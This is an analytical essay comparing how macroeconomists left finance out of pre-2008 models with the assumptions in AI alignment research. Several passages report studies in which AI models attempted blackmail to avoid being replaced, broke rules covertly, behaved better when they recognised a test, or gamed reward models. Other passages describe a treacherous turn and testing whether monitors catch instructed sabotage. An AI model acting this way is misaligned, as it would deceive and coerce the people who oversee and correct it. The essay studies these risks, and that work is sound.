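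Suppose that three equally large groups of people judge answers A, B and C. One group ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The equation gives a probability of two-thirds only when the gap in reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. A would therefore have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible because the gaps around a circle must sum to zero. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Debts cancel in a similar way when a model treats everyone as the same household. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls this inability to capture diverse, possibly cyclic preferences a critical limitation of the method. *Alignment as Institutional Design*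 (2026) draws the political conclusion that averaging the judges' views gives "a compromise that may satisfy no one" and hides the conflict between them.

Alignment research even has a counterpart to approximation around a steady state. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* studies developers who leave the trained system unchanged and use an imperfect reward model only to choose among its answers. The paper measures the reward model's average squared error over all the answers the system gives, so rare answers count for little. If the reward model overrates a one-in-10,000 answer by 10 points, this adds only 0.01 to the average. But a developer who draws 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63 percent chance of drawing the overrated answer at least once, and will probably keep it. The reward model is accurate on the system's usual answers,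 but selecting for high scores leads to unusual ones. The example shows how a small average error can hide a large error on rare answers, but it is not a blind spot, because alignment researchers know this problem well as reward hacking.

For the other frameworks one has to infer the assumptions from the usual way of working, and individual studies depart from it.

| Framework | What varies | What researchers usually hold fixed | What cannot appear |
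|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human or AI feedback | The system's answers | One scale of reward; judgements made on the spot; one system answering one request | Preferences that run in circles; harm that emerges after someone acts on the answer |
| Written constitutions (principles that a system learns to follow) | How well the answers fit the principles | The text, its author and the system | Disputes about who should write the text; principles that misfire when circumstances change |
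| Scalable oversight | The strength of the system and the help its overseer gets | One overseer who wants the right answer, and a question that has one | An overseer under pressure to approve |
| Interpretability | Inputs to the network and activity inside it | One trained network | Behaviour that arises only in exchanges between networks |
| Pre-release evaluation | Tasks, instructions and tools | One version of one system, in short tests before release | Anything that the release itself causes |
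| Agent foundations | The reasoner's beliefs, goals and way of deciding | An idealised reasoner, often alone, with definite goals | Flaws that come from training; commercial pressure on developers |

Some things in the last column are missing because an equation or a definition rules them out, and others because nobody has worked on them yet. An absence is of the first kind if a researcher would have to change the framework itself to include the missing thing, rather than just collect different data.

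The equation excludes preferences that run in circles, since no amount of data will make the gaps add up. Researchers have responded by replacing the equation. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* describes an alternative, which is to find a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the example with three groups, such a system would give A, B and C a third of the time each.

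Delayed harm is different because the equation doesn't exclude it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that training on human feedback treats preferences as stable and lets people judge an answer before they have seen its consequences. Someone who likes a piece of financial advice today may regret it next year. Developers could ask that person again next year, but they mostly don't because a quick judgement is cheaper.

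Developers also keep the reward model fixed more out of habit than necessity. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that they train the reward model, freeze it and then optimise against it, so the system has no live connection to anyone's values until the next retraining. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that newer methods retrain the reward model repeatedly as the system changes.

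The equation can represent some effects of other AI systems, though these are unstudied, and it excludes the rest. A message from another system can be part of the request x, so developers can train for a conversation between two systems without changing the equation. But suppose 10,000 copies of a system advise 10,000 people to sell the same share on the same morning. Each piece of advice may be sound by itself and earn a high reward, just as each investor's selling strategy was sound by itself in 1987. The damage comes from all the answers together, but r(x, y) depends on only one of them.

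Pre-release evaluation excludes the effects of release by definition. In scalable oversight and interpretability, the limits are mostly practical. A researcher could study an overseer whose employer wants a quick approval, or trace a signal through several networks, but either study would take longer and its results would be harder to interpret.

### When leaving something out is defensible

Economists have a good general answer to complaints of this sort, which is that a theory that included everything would be useless. Robert Solow opened a 1956 paper on economic growth by saying that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He thought theorists should simplify in ways that don't affect their results much. He called an assumption crucial if the results do depend heavily on it, and he wanted crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic.

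The reason for an assumption therefore matters. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, distinguishes assumptions that researchers make because an effect is negligible from those they make because they can't otherwise solve the problem. His example is another of Solow's papers, which measured productivity growth. Solow needed to know what it costs firms to produce one more unit, which nobody can observe, so he assumed perfect competition, under which this cost equals the price. Measured this way, productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped the assumption and found that it had produced at least part of this pattern, because firms with market power charge more than this cost. Hindriks considers this kind of correction an important source of progress in economics.

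Economists left finance out of their models for tractability, then treated its effect as though someone had shown it to be negligible. In Caballero's harsher account, modelling shortcuts become part of an artificial reality, everyone adopts its language, and eventually people confuse it with the real one. He allows a modeller to be as unrealistic as necessary about side issues, but expects sensible assumptions about the main subject. A model without banks is fine for studying how slowly wages adjust, but it can't support the advice that a central bank need not worry about a lending boom while inflation is on target.

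Defenders of macroeconomics say that the fault lay elsewhere. Bruegel's *The critique of modern macro*, a round-up of the debate, includes the argument that a large literature on crises existed before 2007, and that if central bank economists ignored it, the blame is theirs and not that of the tools available to them. This is a fair defence of economics as a whole, but it concedes the gap in the models used for advice. Equitable Growth's *A Dissent from Frances Coppola’s Rant on the Importance of Non-Linear Model-Building* holds that the key question since 2008 has been why governments did not use the fiscal and credit tools they had, not how to build nonlinear models. That may well be right about the long slump, but it doesn't explain why the models gave no warning beforehand.

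As a compromise, Blanchard suggests that economists can go on using models of normal times if governments keep the economy well away from its "dark corners", where small shocks can do great harm. Economists would also need separate models to detect when danger is near, and he doubts that anyone can yet combine the two kinds. Using separate models works only if advisers consult both and know what each lacks. Colander and colleagues say researchers have an ethical duty to tell users where their models break down. They believe that most of the financial economists whose models underlay the new securities knew how fragile those models were but didn't think it was their job to warn anybody.

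The same defence applies to much alignment research. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system will deceive its user can reasonably test that system alone. The defence fails when a company concludes from a system's good behaviour in isolated tests that it is safe to give the system to a hundred million people, because that also depends on what happens when many copies act at once and people start to rely on them. How much an assumption matters also depends on its purpose. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that people who fear a takeover by very capable systems may object to a proposal because it makes systems more competent, while people who worry about blundering systems want greater competence. A framework suited to one of these fears may leave out most of what matters for the other.

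### Whether AI researchers loosen the constraint

AI systems now do much of the work in many kinds of research, including alignment research, and this could weaken the argument that researchers leave out mechanisms to keep their models tractable. If economists assumed linearity because nonlinear models took too long to solve, AI that can do the mathematics quickly and cheaply removes that reason. Alignment researchers can likewise ask AI to simulate thousands of interacting systems, follow up on users' judgements for months, or test a dozen replacements for an equation chosen for convenience.

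But AI doesn't speed up all research equally. AI systems are easiest to train, and their work is easiest to trust, on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a proof or a test score. Suppose a research team could once finish either one checkable project or one uncheckable project in a year, and AI now lets it finish ten checkable ones. A team that chose the uncheckable project used to give up one finished paper and now gives up ten. If universities and companies reward finished papers, effort will move towards work that a program can check. Programs can't check answers to questions about who oversees the overseers or how companies behave under competition, so these questions could drop out of research, as the interior of Africa dropped off the maps Krugman describes.

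The opposite could also happen if AI quickly solves the checkable problems, because judgement about the remaining ones may then be the only scarce thing human researchers can offer. Much depends on what employers reward, as Akerlof argued about economics. Blanchard's history gives some reason for pessimism, since economists kept their benign view of fluctuations after the technical obstacle had gone. An early sign would be whether alignment researchers use AI to study situations that used to be too complicated, or to run many more experiments on one system at a time.

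## Why evidence from calm periods hid the omission

Economists dropped finance because richer models were hard to solve, but they also had evidence that made them feel safe without it. Christiano and colleagues defend them by pointing out that postwar recessions had not looked financial and that adding financial frictions to models had made little difference. Financial trouble also seemed to do little wider harm. Share prices collapsed in 1987, and the technology bubble burst in 2001, with only minor effects on output. The savings and loan crisis, which ruined many American mortgage lenders in the late 1980s and early 1990s, stayed local.

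### How much sixty quiet years can show

The same article contains a number that allows a check on the first part of this defence. A full-blown crisis, Christiano and colleagues write, happens two or three times a century in a developed economy like the United States. If crises arrive at random at a constant rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is

P(none in T years) = e^(−rT)

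If a country averages two crises a century, r is 0.02 and the chance of 60 years without one is e^(−1.2), or 30 percent. At three a century, the chance is e^(−1.8), or 17 percent. A country could therefore go from the end of the Second World War to 2007 without a crisis by luck. The chance would drop below 5 percent only after about 100 crisis-free years at the higher rate, or 150 at the lower.

The quiet years were still some evidence that crises had ended. Suppose that in 1945 an economist had thought it equally likely that crises were over for good and that they would continue at two or three a century. After 60 years without one, the economist should have lowered the probability that they would continue from 50 percent to between 14 and 23 percent. That is a substantial drop, but few people would ignore a one-in-six chance that crises would continue.

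Assuming a constant rate of crises is a simplification. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor collected annual data on 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. They found almost no crises between 1945 and 1971, when banks held plenty of safe assets and borrowed little, but crises then became more common again. The early postwar calm was probably not just luck, but the banking system that helped produce it no longer existed by 2007.

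Economists could have enlarged their sample by looking at more countries. Crises spread across borders, so 14 countries provide much less information than 14 independent samples would. If crises were independent, the chance of all 14 countries going 60 years without one would be about one in 20 million, even at the lower rate. But other countries did have banking crises. Spain had one in the late 1970s, Norway, Sweden and Finland had theirs around 1990, and Japan's lasted for much of the 1990s.

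*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and colleagues, 2022) found a strong pattern using only postwar data from 42 countries. After three years of fast growth in both credit and asset prices, the probability of a crisis within the next three years was about 40 percent, against about 7 percent in normal times. A crisis was still less likely than not, but a central bank would want to know about a risk nearly six times the normal one. Both studies were published after the crash, but most of their data came from before it.

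### Frictions that looked small

Christiano and colleagues support the claim that financial frictions have a small effect by citing 2016 work by Lindé, Smets and Wouters on the financial accelerator, the loop in which weaker borrowers pay more for credit. They also cite Kocherlakota's *Creating Business Cycles Through Credit Constraints* (2000), which is about limits on how much people can borrow.

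Kocherlakota imagined farmers who split each corn harvest between eating and planting. A farmer who has room to borrow can get through a bad year without planting less. If she owes 90 and lenders will let her owe up to 100, then (ignoring interest) a loss of 8 has no effect on later harvests. A loss of 15 uses up her credit, so she has to plant less, and her output takes years to recover.

He then let the farmers borrow up to the value of their land. Now a loss can feed on itself, because farmers who plant less make land less valuable, and cheaper land means they can borrow less. For a small loss that hits farmers already at their limit, the next harvest falls by the loss multiplied by

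α₁(1 − βα₁) / (1 − α₂ − βα₁)

where α₁ is the share of output due to capital (here the seed corn), α₂ is the share due to land, and β is the weight farmers give to the next period. With β at 0.97, α₁ at 0.1 and α₂ at 0.9, a loss of 1 reduces the next harvest by 30. But in the United States capital and land together account for less than 40 percent of output. If each has a share of 0.2, a loss of 1 reduces the next harvest by only 0.27.

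This is a fair reason to doubt that falling land prices amplify shocks much, and it doesn't depend on data from calm periods. But such data can mislead us about the first half of Kocherlakota's argument. As long as losses are small compared with what people can still borrow, a credit limit doesn't show up in the statistics, however much harm it would do later. Kocherlakota knew this, and ended by asking what would happen if a stock market bubble burst. He answered that output would dip slightly if producers had plenty of other savings, but could fall "dramatically" if they were close to their borrowing limits.

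The result hardest for the critics to explain comes from Brzoza-Brzezina and Kolasa (2012), in *Bayesian evaluation of DSGE models with financial frictions*. They fitted the standard model, a version with the financial accelerator and a version with collateral limits to American data from 1970 to 2010. The accelerator didn't clearly improve the fit, and the collateral limits often made it worse. Neither version gave financial factors a much larger role in the 2007–09 recession than in several earlier ones. The data include the crash, so a calm sample period can't explain these results.

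The study was done after the crisis, though, so it is a weak defence of what economists did before 2008. It also used linear approximations, and borrowers in the collateral version are always at their limit, so the model can't represent the change from easy to exhausted credit that matters for Kocherlakota's farmers. Brzoza-Brzezina and Kolasa concluded that neither of the two standard ways of adding finance to a model was enough to explain the crisis. They thought economists needed models with explicit banks, or with borrowing limits that apply only some of the time.

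Modellers had also judged their solution methods by their accuracy in calm conditions. Christiano and colleagues defend linear approximations partly by arguing that they are very accurate for shocks of the size that seemed relevant in postwar American data.

Galvão, Giraitis and colleagues (2016), in *A time varying DSGE model with financial frictions*, came closest to testing whether the financial accelerator was weak in calm periods or just rarely triggered. They added the accelerator to the Smets-Wouters model and let its coefficients drift over time. The coefficient that measures how much more lenders charge indebted firms stayed roughly constant for 30 years, but the financial shocks were small from 1985 to 2007 and then grew sharply. A typical financial shock moved output twice as much in 2007–2011 as in the two decades before. The link between finance and output was therefore present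 during the calm years, when the shocks acting through it were small.

### Rerunning the forecasts of 2007 to 2009

If the standard model went wrong because it lacked finance, a version with finance should have done better in the crisis. Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide tested this for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by rerunning forecasts for three dates, using only the data available on each. One model was essentially that of Smets and Wouters. The other added the accelerator and data on the credit spread, the extra interest that fairly risky companies pay compared with the government. They also ran this second model with spreads from the quarter that had just ended, before official output figures for that quarter had come out. They compared the forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus of professional forecasters.

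| Date of forecast | Professional forecasters | Model without finance | Model with finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Growth of about 2 percent a year or more | Growth close to zero in early 2008 | Slightly gloomier; with current spreads, a chance of more than 25 percent that output would shrink |
| July 2008 | Weak 2008, rebound in 2009 | Much the same | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound |
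| January 2009 | Steep fall in late 2008 | A rebound | No rebound; with current spreads, about the same fall as the professionals |

Del Negro and colleagues write that by January 2009 the model without finance was in "la-la land". Its data stopped in September 2008 and included no credit spreads. Professional forecasters had followed the news all autumn, but a model whose only current data were the credit spread and the Fed's interest rate did about as well as they did. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) confirms that such a model, built entirely from parts that economists had published before 2008, predicts a sharp contraction as soon as financial stress jumps in late 2008.

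These successes came after the crisis had already begun. In July 2008 neither model predicted that autumn's collapse, though the one with finance gave bad outcomes enough weight that the collapse fell just outside its 90 percent range. The credit spread rises when lenders are already afraid, and the accelerator calculates how their fear will affect output. Neither model contains a run, so the reruns can't show whether a model with one would have given earlier warning. They do show that leaving out even the simpler kind of finance made the forecasts worse when accuracy mattered most.

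### How calm selects the wrong model

*Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2013) compared the two models' forecasts from 1992 to 2011, scoring each by the probability it had given to what then happened. The model without finance did better in the quiet years of the mid and late 1990s. The model with finance did better in the early 2000s and in the crisis, and by a much larger margin. Del Negro and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why economists neglected models with finance before 2008. In a 2015 Liberty Street Economics blog post, *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, the same three economists write that many macroeconomists had thought credit spreads were not much help in forecasting.

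*Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions* (Kolasa and Rubaszek, 2014) found a similar pattern in a separate test. From 1990 to 2007, adding frictions did not improve the forecasts overall and made their stated ranges of uncertainty less accurate. From late 2007 to 2010, a model with mortgages and house prices made errors 15 to 35 percent smaller for output, consumption and investment than the model without finance. The version with frictions in lending to firms had mixed results, and no model predicted the scale of the slump. The housing model's success is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because by 2014 it was well known that the crisis had started in housing.

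An invented example shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose that in each calm quarter a simple model gives a probability of 0.50 to what happens, and a model with finance gives 0.45, because it reserves some probability for trouble that doesn't come. In a crisis quarter the simple model gives 0.001 and the other 0.05. After 15 calm years, or 60 quarters, the record favours the simple model by

(0.50 / 0.45)⁶⁰ ≈ 560 to 1

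The simple model has the better record in calm times because it leaves out finance, the dangerous part. An economist who always used the model with the best record would therefore enter a crisis with the wrong one. Data from the first quarter of the crisis favour the model with finance by 50 to 1, but the simple model is still ahead by 11 to 1 overall, so she would keep it for another quarter. She could make this mistake just by comparing the models honestly on the data she has, even if she believed crises were possible, had no dislike of finance and found it easy to model.

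A simple remedy in this example is to average the two forecasts. Equal weights give 0.475 in a calm quarter, a loss of one-twentieth, and about 0.026 in a crisis quarter, which is 25 times better than the simple model alone. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide developed a more refined version, in which the weights shift with recent performance. The model with finance kept a substantial weight even in quiet years, and its weight had already risen by the time Lehman failed. They conclude that economists had some reason not to rely on it exclusively, but no reason to ignore it. Their 20 years of data contain only two turbulent periods, too few to tell how quickly the weights would shift next time.

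Christiano and colleagues propose another way to deal with the shortage of crises, which is to use a plausible theory of runs to estimate how likely a run is from data gathered in ordinary times. The theory identifies which quantities matter. For the shadow banks, these are their debts and the fire-sale value of their assets, and a supervisor can in principle estimate both before anyone panics. Engineers similarly learn about a bridge's strength by testing steel instead of waiting for a collapse. But this method works only if someone has already included runs in the theory.

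### The sample behind claims of AI safety

Alignment researchers have a much shorter record than macroeconomists had. Most of their evidence comes from short tests of current AI systems, usually one or a few at a time, with nothing real at stake. Ordinary use produces far more data, but developers replace their systems every few months, so a large part of that data comes from systems weaker than the next one.

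The arithmetic for quiet years also applies to clean tests. If a system has no failures in n independent tests, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which at a billion requests a day would mean 300,000 failures daily. More tests would lower this limit, but only for the kinds of situations they sample. They provide no evidence about a failure that requires months of growing reliance, a real chance to seize something valuable, or many other AI systems.

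AI researchers have one great advantage over economists: they can stage a crisis to see what happens, while economists can't stage a bank run in a real economy. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 AI models access to email at fictional companies and arranged for some of them to discover that they were about to be replaced. In one version, the model could prevent this by threatening to expose an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of the trials. The researchers knew of no such case in actual use, so they could not have learned this from a longer record of uneventful use. The 96 percent is not an estimate of how often blackmail would happen in an office, because they designed the situation to leave the model few other options.

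An AI system may recognise that a crisis is staged, a problem that bank data don't have. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed 55 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test, though those trials may have differed in other ways too. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined the question more directly. The training it tested reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 kinds of test. The training also made o3 more likely to remark that it was being tested, and the paper found evidence that this awareness itself lowers the rate, so some of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that models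 have become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

In this respect, alignment researchers are worse off than the economists were. The postwar calm misled economists, but the economy really was calm, whereas an AI system may behave well in a test because of the test itself.

The bias in comparing economic models could also affect how companies choose AI safeguards, although this is an inference from the economics and researchers have not measured it in AI companies. Suppose a company tests a monitor that wrongly stops one legitimate task in a thousand. In every week without a serious incident, the company does better without the monitor. If it chooses safeguards by their results in ordinary use, it will tend to drop the ones that help only in a disaster.

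### Disasters imagined in advance

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that their field began with disasters that had not happened. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation serves its aims, and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Anyone who takes this argument seriously already knows that good behaviour by today's systems is poor evidence about much stronger ones. Researchers who stage situations in which an AI system might resort to blackmail or sabotage are looking for problems that have not appeared in ordinary use. Macroeconomists before 2008 ran no comparable tests on their standard model.

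Bostrom's warning shows that the whole field has not been lulled by calm, but it is less reassuring about particular omissions. Hyman Minsky argued for decades that long stability encourages people to borrow more and so makes a crisis more likely, yet his argument had little influence on the standard macroeconomic model. Bostrom's warning, though well known, is likewise useful only if it affects the advice companies receive, and a company deciding whether to release a system has test results in front of it. His scenario also concerns a single system with aims of its own, and people who prepare for that disaster may run few tests for other kinds.

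If a theory predicts good behaviour right up to the disaster, good behaviour can't count against it, so calm periods can't help anyone judge whether the theory is true. Researchers can get around this by measuring something that is visible in calm periods and bears on how bad a disaster would be. A supervisor, for example, could have compared the shadow banks' debts with what their assets would fetch in a fire sale. In AI control, researchers instruct one system to attempt sabotage and count how often the monitors catch it. This gives some evidence of how well the safeguards work even if no system has ever tried sabotage unprompted, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to include.

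## Reliance on one family of models

A simplification that hides a danger from one economist does less harm if her colleagues use models that simplify differently. Calm years are also less misleading if someone still uses a rival model. By 2008 macroeconomists had lost most of this protection because nearly all of them built on the same family of models. They had agreed in this way twice, in the 1950s and again by the mid-2000s, and both times they left out financial panics.

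### How macroeconomists came to agree

In chapter 12 of *The General Theory* (1936), Keynes described financial markets in which investors try to guess what other investors will think, and he blamed slumps largely on the fragility this creates. The economists who turned his book into a standard model worked mostly from other chapters. Akerlof's *What They Were Thinking Then* traces this to a 1937 article by John Hicks, which kept only some of Keynes's elements. Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook for beginners and Gardner Ackley's 1961 textbook for advanced students followed Hicks's article.

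The promoters of this synthesis wanted the profession to unite behind using government spending and taxes against unemployment, and a model with a classical supply side made that easier. Akerlof thinks this had a serious drawback, because economists got used to what he calls "one-deviation-at-a-time" analysis, starting from an economy that works perfectly and changing one thing. But some mechanisms need two flaws together. The run on the shadow banks, for instance, needed both short-term debt and a fire-sale discount. With long-term loans, the banks could have waited for prices to recover, and at normal prices they could have repaid everybody. Ten possible flaws give ten models with one flaw but 45 with two, so this habit leaves most combinations unexamined.

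Students learned the synthesis as settled knowledge. Akerlof recalls that graduate students at MIT got the message that economists had solved the problem of stabilising the economy, and that current research on business cycles was "beyond our pay grade". He accepts as much of the blame as anyone because, though he tried to change, he was also one of those macroeconomists. In *Required Reading on the History of (Macro)economic Thought*, the economist Menzie Chinn writes that people in neighbouring specialities who had studied crises in countries such as Thailand and Korea found the 2008 crisis a little less surprising. He adds that nobody ever invited him into the research group where American macroeconomists discussed fluctuations.

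The first consensus broke up in the 1970s, when Lucas and Thomas Sargent declared Keynesian predictions "wildly incorrect". According to Blanchard's 2008 account, for about fifteen years one camp built models in which markets worked almost perfectly, while the other studied particular imperfections, including slow price adjustment and limits on credit. Each thought the other was doing bad economics. The consensus that eventually followed combined the first camp's methods with the second camp's work on slow price adjustment, but left limits on credit out of the basic model.

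Blanchard saw the drawbacks of this peace clearly. He compared the typical macroeconomic article to a haiku because it starts from the standard model, adds one twist, runs a simulation and ends with a verdict on welfare. Akerlof describes a similar habit from half a century earlier. Blanchard also complained that modellers copied doubtful assumptions from one another because they could then blame someone else for them. He thought one of these, that firms automatically raise their prices in line with past inflation, was simply false. Economists even used roughly the same models for rich and emerging economies. He wrote that there was "such a thing as too much convergence", and he noted that the crisis then unfolding had shown that financial institutions matter. Still, he judged that none of these problems was fatal.

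Central banks took up the same models. A month after Blanchard's article, Tovar (2008), in *DSGE models and central banks*, listed DSGE models at the central banks of Canada, England, Chile, Peru, Norway and Sweden, at the European Central Bank and at the Federal Reserve. Tovar, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, thought their main weakness was possibly that they didn't treat financial markets properly. He also reported that the models played only a small part in formal decisions at most central banks, with Canada, England, Chile, Norway and Sweden among the exceptions. One official told him that fitting such a model to an emerging economy's data was "like driving a Ferrari on a bumpy road". So in 2007 the models influenced central bankers less through their use in formal decisions than through their effect on what economists had learned to think about.

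Young economists had a career incentive to stay close to the common model. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and promotion in economics*, followed people hired by the 35 leading American economics departments between 1996 and 2010. Those with three articles in the five most prestigious journals received tenure at 4.7 times the rate of those with similar records in other journals. Heckman and Moktan also asked junior economists to imagine two candidates with equally good work, only one of whom had published it in the top five. Respondents at the ten highest-ranked departments gave that candidate an 89 percent chance of getting tenure ahead of the other. Yet the five journals are an unreliable guide to quality, since three other journals published 13.6 percent of the most-cited 1 percent of articles.

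Heckman and Moktan argue that this system favours follow-up work over new ideas. But their figures cover all of economics, so they can't show that the journals kept finance out of macroeconomics, and one of the five, the *Journal of Political Economy*, published Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs. Shared training doesn't fully explain the omission either. *Memoirs of a Would-be Macroeconomist* calls Stanley Fischer, who taught at MIT, the Genghis Khan of the field because so many macroeconomists descend from him through their doctoral supervisors. But Bernanke, one of Fischer's students, studied what the standard model lacked. Journals and teachers made it easier to build a career without reading the work on finance, though they did not stop economists from writing it.

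### When agreement helps and when it hurts

A shared model saves researchers a lot of work. Blanchard compares the basic New Keynesian model to the main piece in a construction set. Researchers can attach short-sighted consumers, limits on borrowing or a second country to it, use one another's additions, and argue about magnitudes instead of first principles. When he surveyed leading macroeconomists for his 2025 retrospective, 17 of the 27 who replied thought the field had largely converged, and 17 thought it was going in the right direction. Nobody proposed a fundamentally different approach, though he admits he asked only mainstream economists.

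The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out in 1990 when a scientific community should nevertheless divide its effort. Suppose 100 researchers can attack a problem in two ways. The better approach has a 60 percent chance of success if all of them work on it, and 56 percent if 80 do, because the last 20 add little. The other approach looks worse, but 20 people would give it a 25 percent chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

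1 − (0.44 × 0.75) = 0.67

The community has a 67 percent chance of success if its 100 researchers split up across approaches, and a 60 percent chance if they all work on the same one. But if each researcher joins the approach most likely to succeed, they will all choose the same one.

Researchers' desire for credit can correct this. If the people behind a successful approach share the credit equally, each of the 80 can expect 0.56/80, or 0.7 percent of a full discovery, while each of the 20 can expect 0.25/20, or 1.25 percent. Anyone who wants credit therefore has a reason to move to the less popular approach. This works only if success brings the same credit under either approach. If the leading journals prefer extensions of the standard model, as Heckman and Moktan's argument suggests they might, the incentive to switch weakens or disappears.

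Kevin Zollman modelled researchers who, unlike Kitcher's, have to learn their chances of success from experiments. Each researcher chooses between two methods, such as an old treatment and a new one. She starts with an opinion about how well each works and only uses the one she currently thinks is better. She revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The modeller sets the number of researchers, their contacts, their initial opinions, the size of each trial and the true success rates. The simulation shows how often the group settles on the better method and how long it takes.

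Zollman (2007) found that groups whose members hear less about one another's results can be more reliable, though slower. As a simplified example, suppose ten doctors know that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures 60 percent, but they don't know this, and each doctor tries it on ten people. A doctor abandons it for good if fewer than half of the patients she knows about recover. If the doctors keep their results to themselves, each has a 17 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 60 million. If they pool their results, each doctor's chance of giving up falls to 1.7 percent, but if one gives up, they all do. After that nobody uses the new treatment, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

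Zollman's real-world example was the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but most researchers dropped the idea after Eddy Palmer published a study in 1954 that found no bacteria in tissue from more than a thousand patients. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s. If Palmer's study had been less well known, someone might have kept looking.

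Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), reran Zollman's model with many other settings and found that limiting contact helps only in a narrow range of them, mainly when there are few researchers, trials are small and the two methods are almost equally good. In the example with the doctors, if the new treatment cures 80 percent of patients, the chance that pooled results mislead everyone falls below one in a billion, and keeping results secret only causes delay. Researchers seldom know which setting matches their own field, so Zollman's model is a poor reason to limit contact between scientists.

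These models consistently support a more modest lesson, that a group should try several approaches for a while before settling on one. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2010), researchers can maintain that variety either by sharing less or by starting with strong opinions, but if they do both, they may never agree.

The ulcer case also illustrates a danger that Zollman's model doesn't include, which is that more data can't correct an error built into everyone's method. Palmer's mistake came from using a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, not from an unlucky sample, so examining another thousand patients in the same way would probably have given the same answer. The macroeconomists who found that financial frictions had small effects were in a similar position, since many of them had used the same linear approximations. They needed someone to try a different method,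 and sharing less would not have helped them.

### Counting approaches to alignment

How concentrated is alignment research? Economists have a simple index for such questions, which they use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Take each approach's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

If five approaches account for 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of papers, H is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025, or 0.325. This is the chance that two papers picked at random (allowing the same one twice) belong to the same approach. Dividing 1 by H gives 3.1, so the papers are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among three approaches.

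The most useful data come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by the research group Arb Research that covers December 2024 to November 2025. It sorts papers and posts into research agendas and the agendas into seven broad groups. Adding up its lists gives these totals, in which some works appear more than once:

| Group | Listed works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling current models | 222 | 29% |
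| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Many systems, or many people's values | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

For the seven groups, H is 0.22, equivalent to about four and a half groups of equal size. For the 74 separate agendas, H is only 0.024, equivalent to about 42 agendas of equal size. The measured concentration of the same papers therefore depends on how finely one groups them.

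Either way, alignment researchers look less uniform than macroeconomists did. Blanchard reports that since the mid-2000s every general equilibrium model in the *NBER Macroeconomics Annual*, a leading yearly volume, has had a DSGE-like structure. Those models have an H of 1 when grouped by broad type, but they too would look varied if one counted each added twist as a separate approach.

Papers are a poor measure of effort, though. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, a category that includes training on human feedback. Most of the industry funds this work, and at most leading companies the teams that prepare models for release do it. Yet the review lists only 18 works in this category, about 2 percent of the total. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on the review's website, estimates that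 between 2 and 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. If each of the other 72 agendas had ten people, iterative alignment would employ about 40 percent of the field's staff, and the field would be as concentrated as one divided equally among about six agendas, compared with 42 when measured by papers. Ten is a guess, but any plausible number gives a much higher concentration than the papers do.

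The review's limits mostly make the field look tidier than it is. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says it mostly captured problems that people can already write papers about. It also left out policy and misuse. A reader from AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, pointed out that the works listed under the company's agenda had titles that seemed invented. The field also changes a lot in a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, includes assessing "downstream impact" and the risk of losing control among its topics, but a list of priorities doesn't show how many people work on each.

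### Many agendas, fewer assumptions

People in the field have complained for years about an intellectual monoculture. The older version of the complaint was that newcomers had to accept the main ideas of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, to be taken seriously. People who all start from the same books are likely to make the same mistakes. Others replied that Stuart Russell, who founded the centre at Berkeley, and many researchers at the companies knew those books well and agreed with only parts of them. Some had started work on AI safety before reading them.

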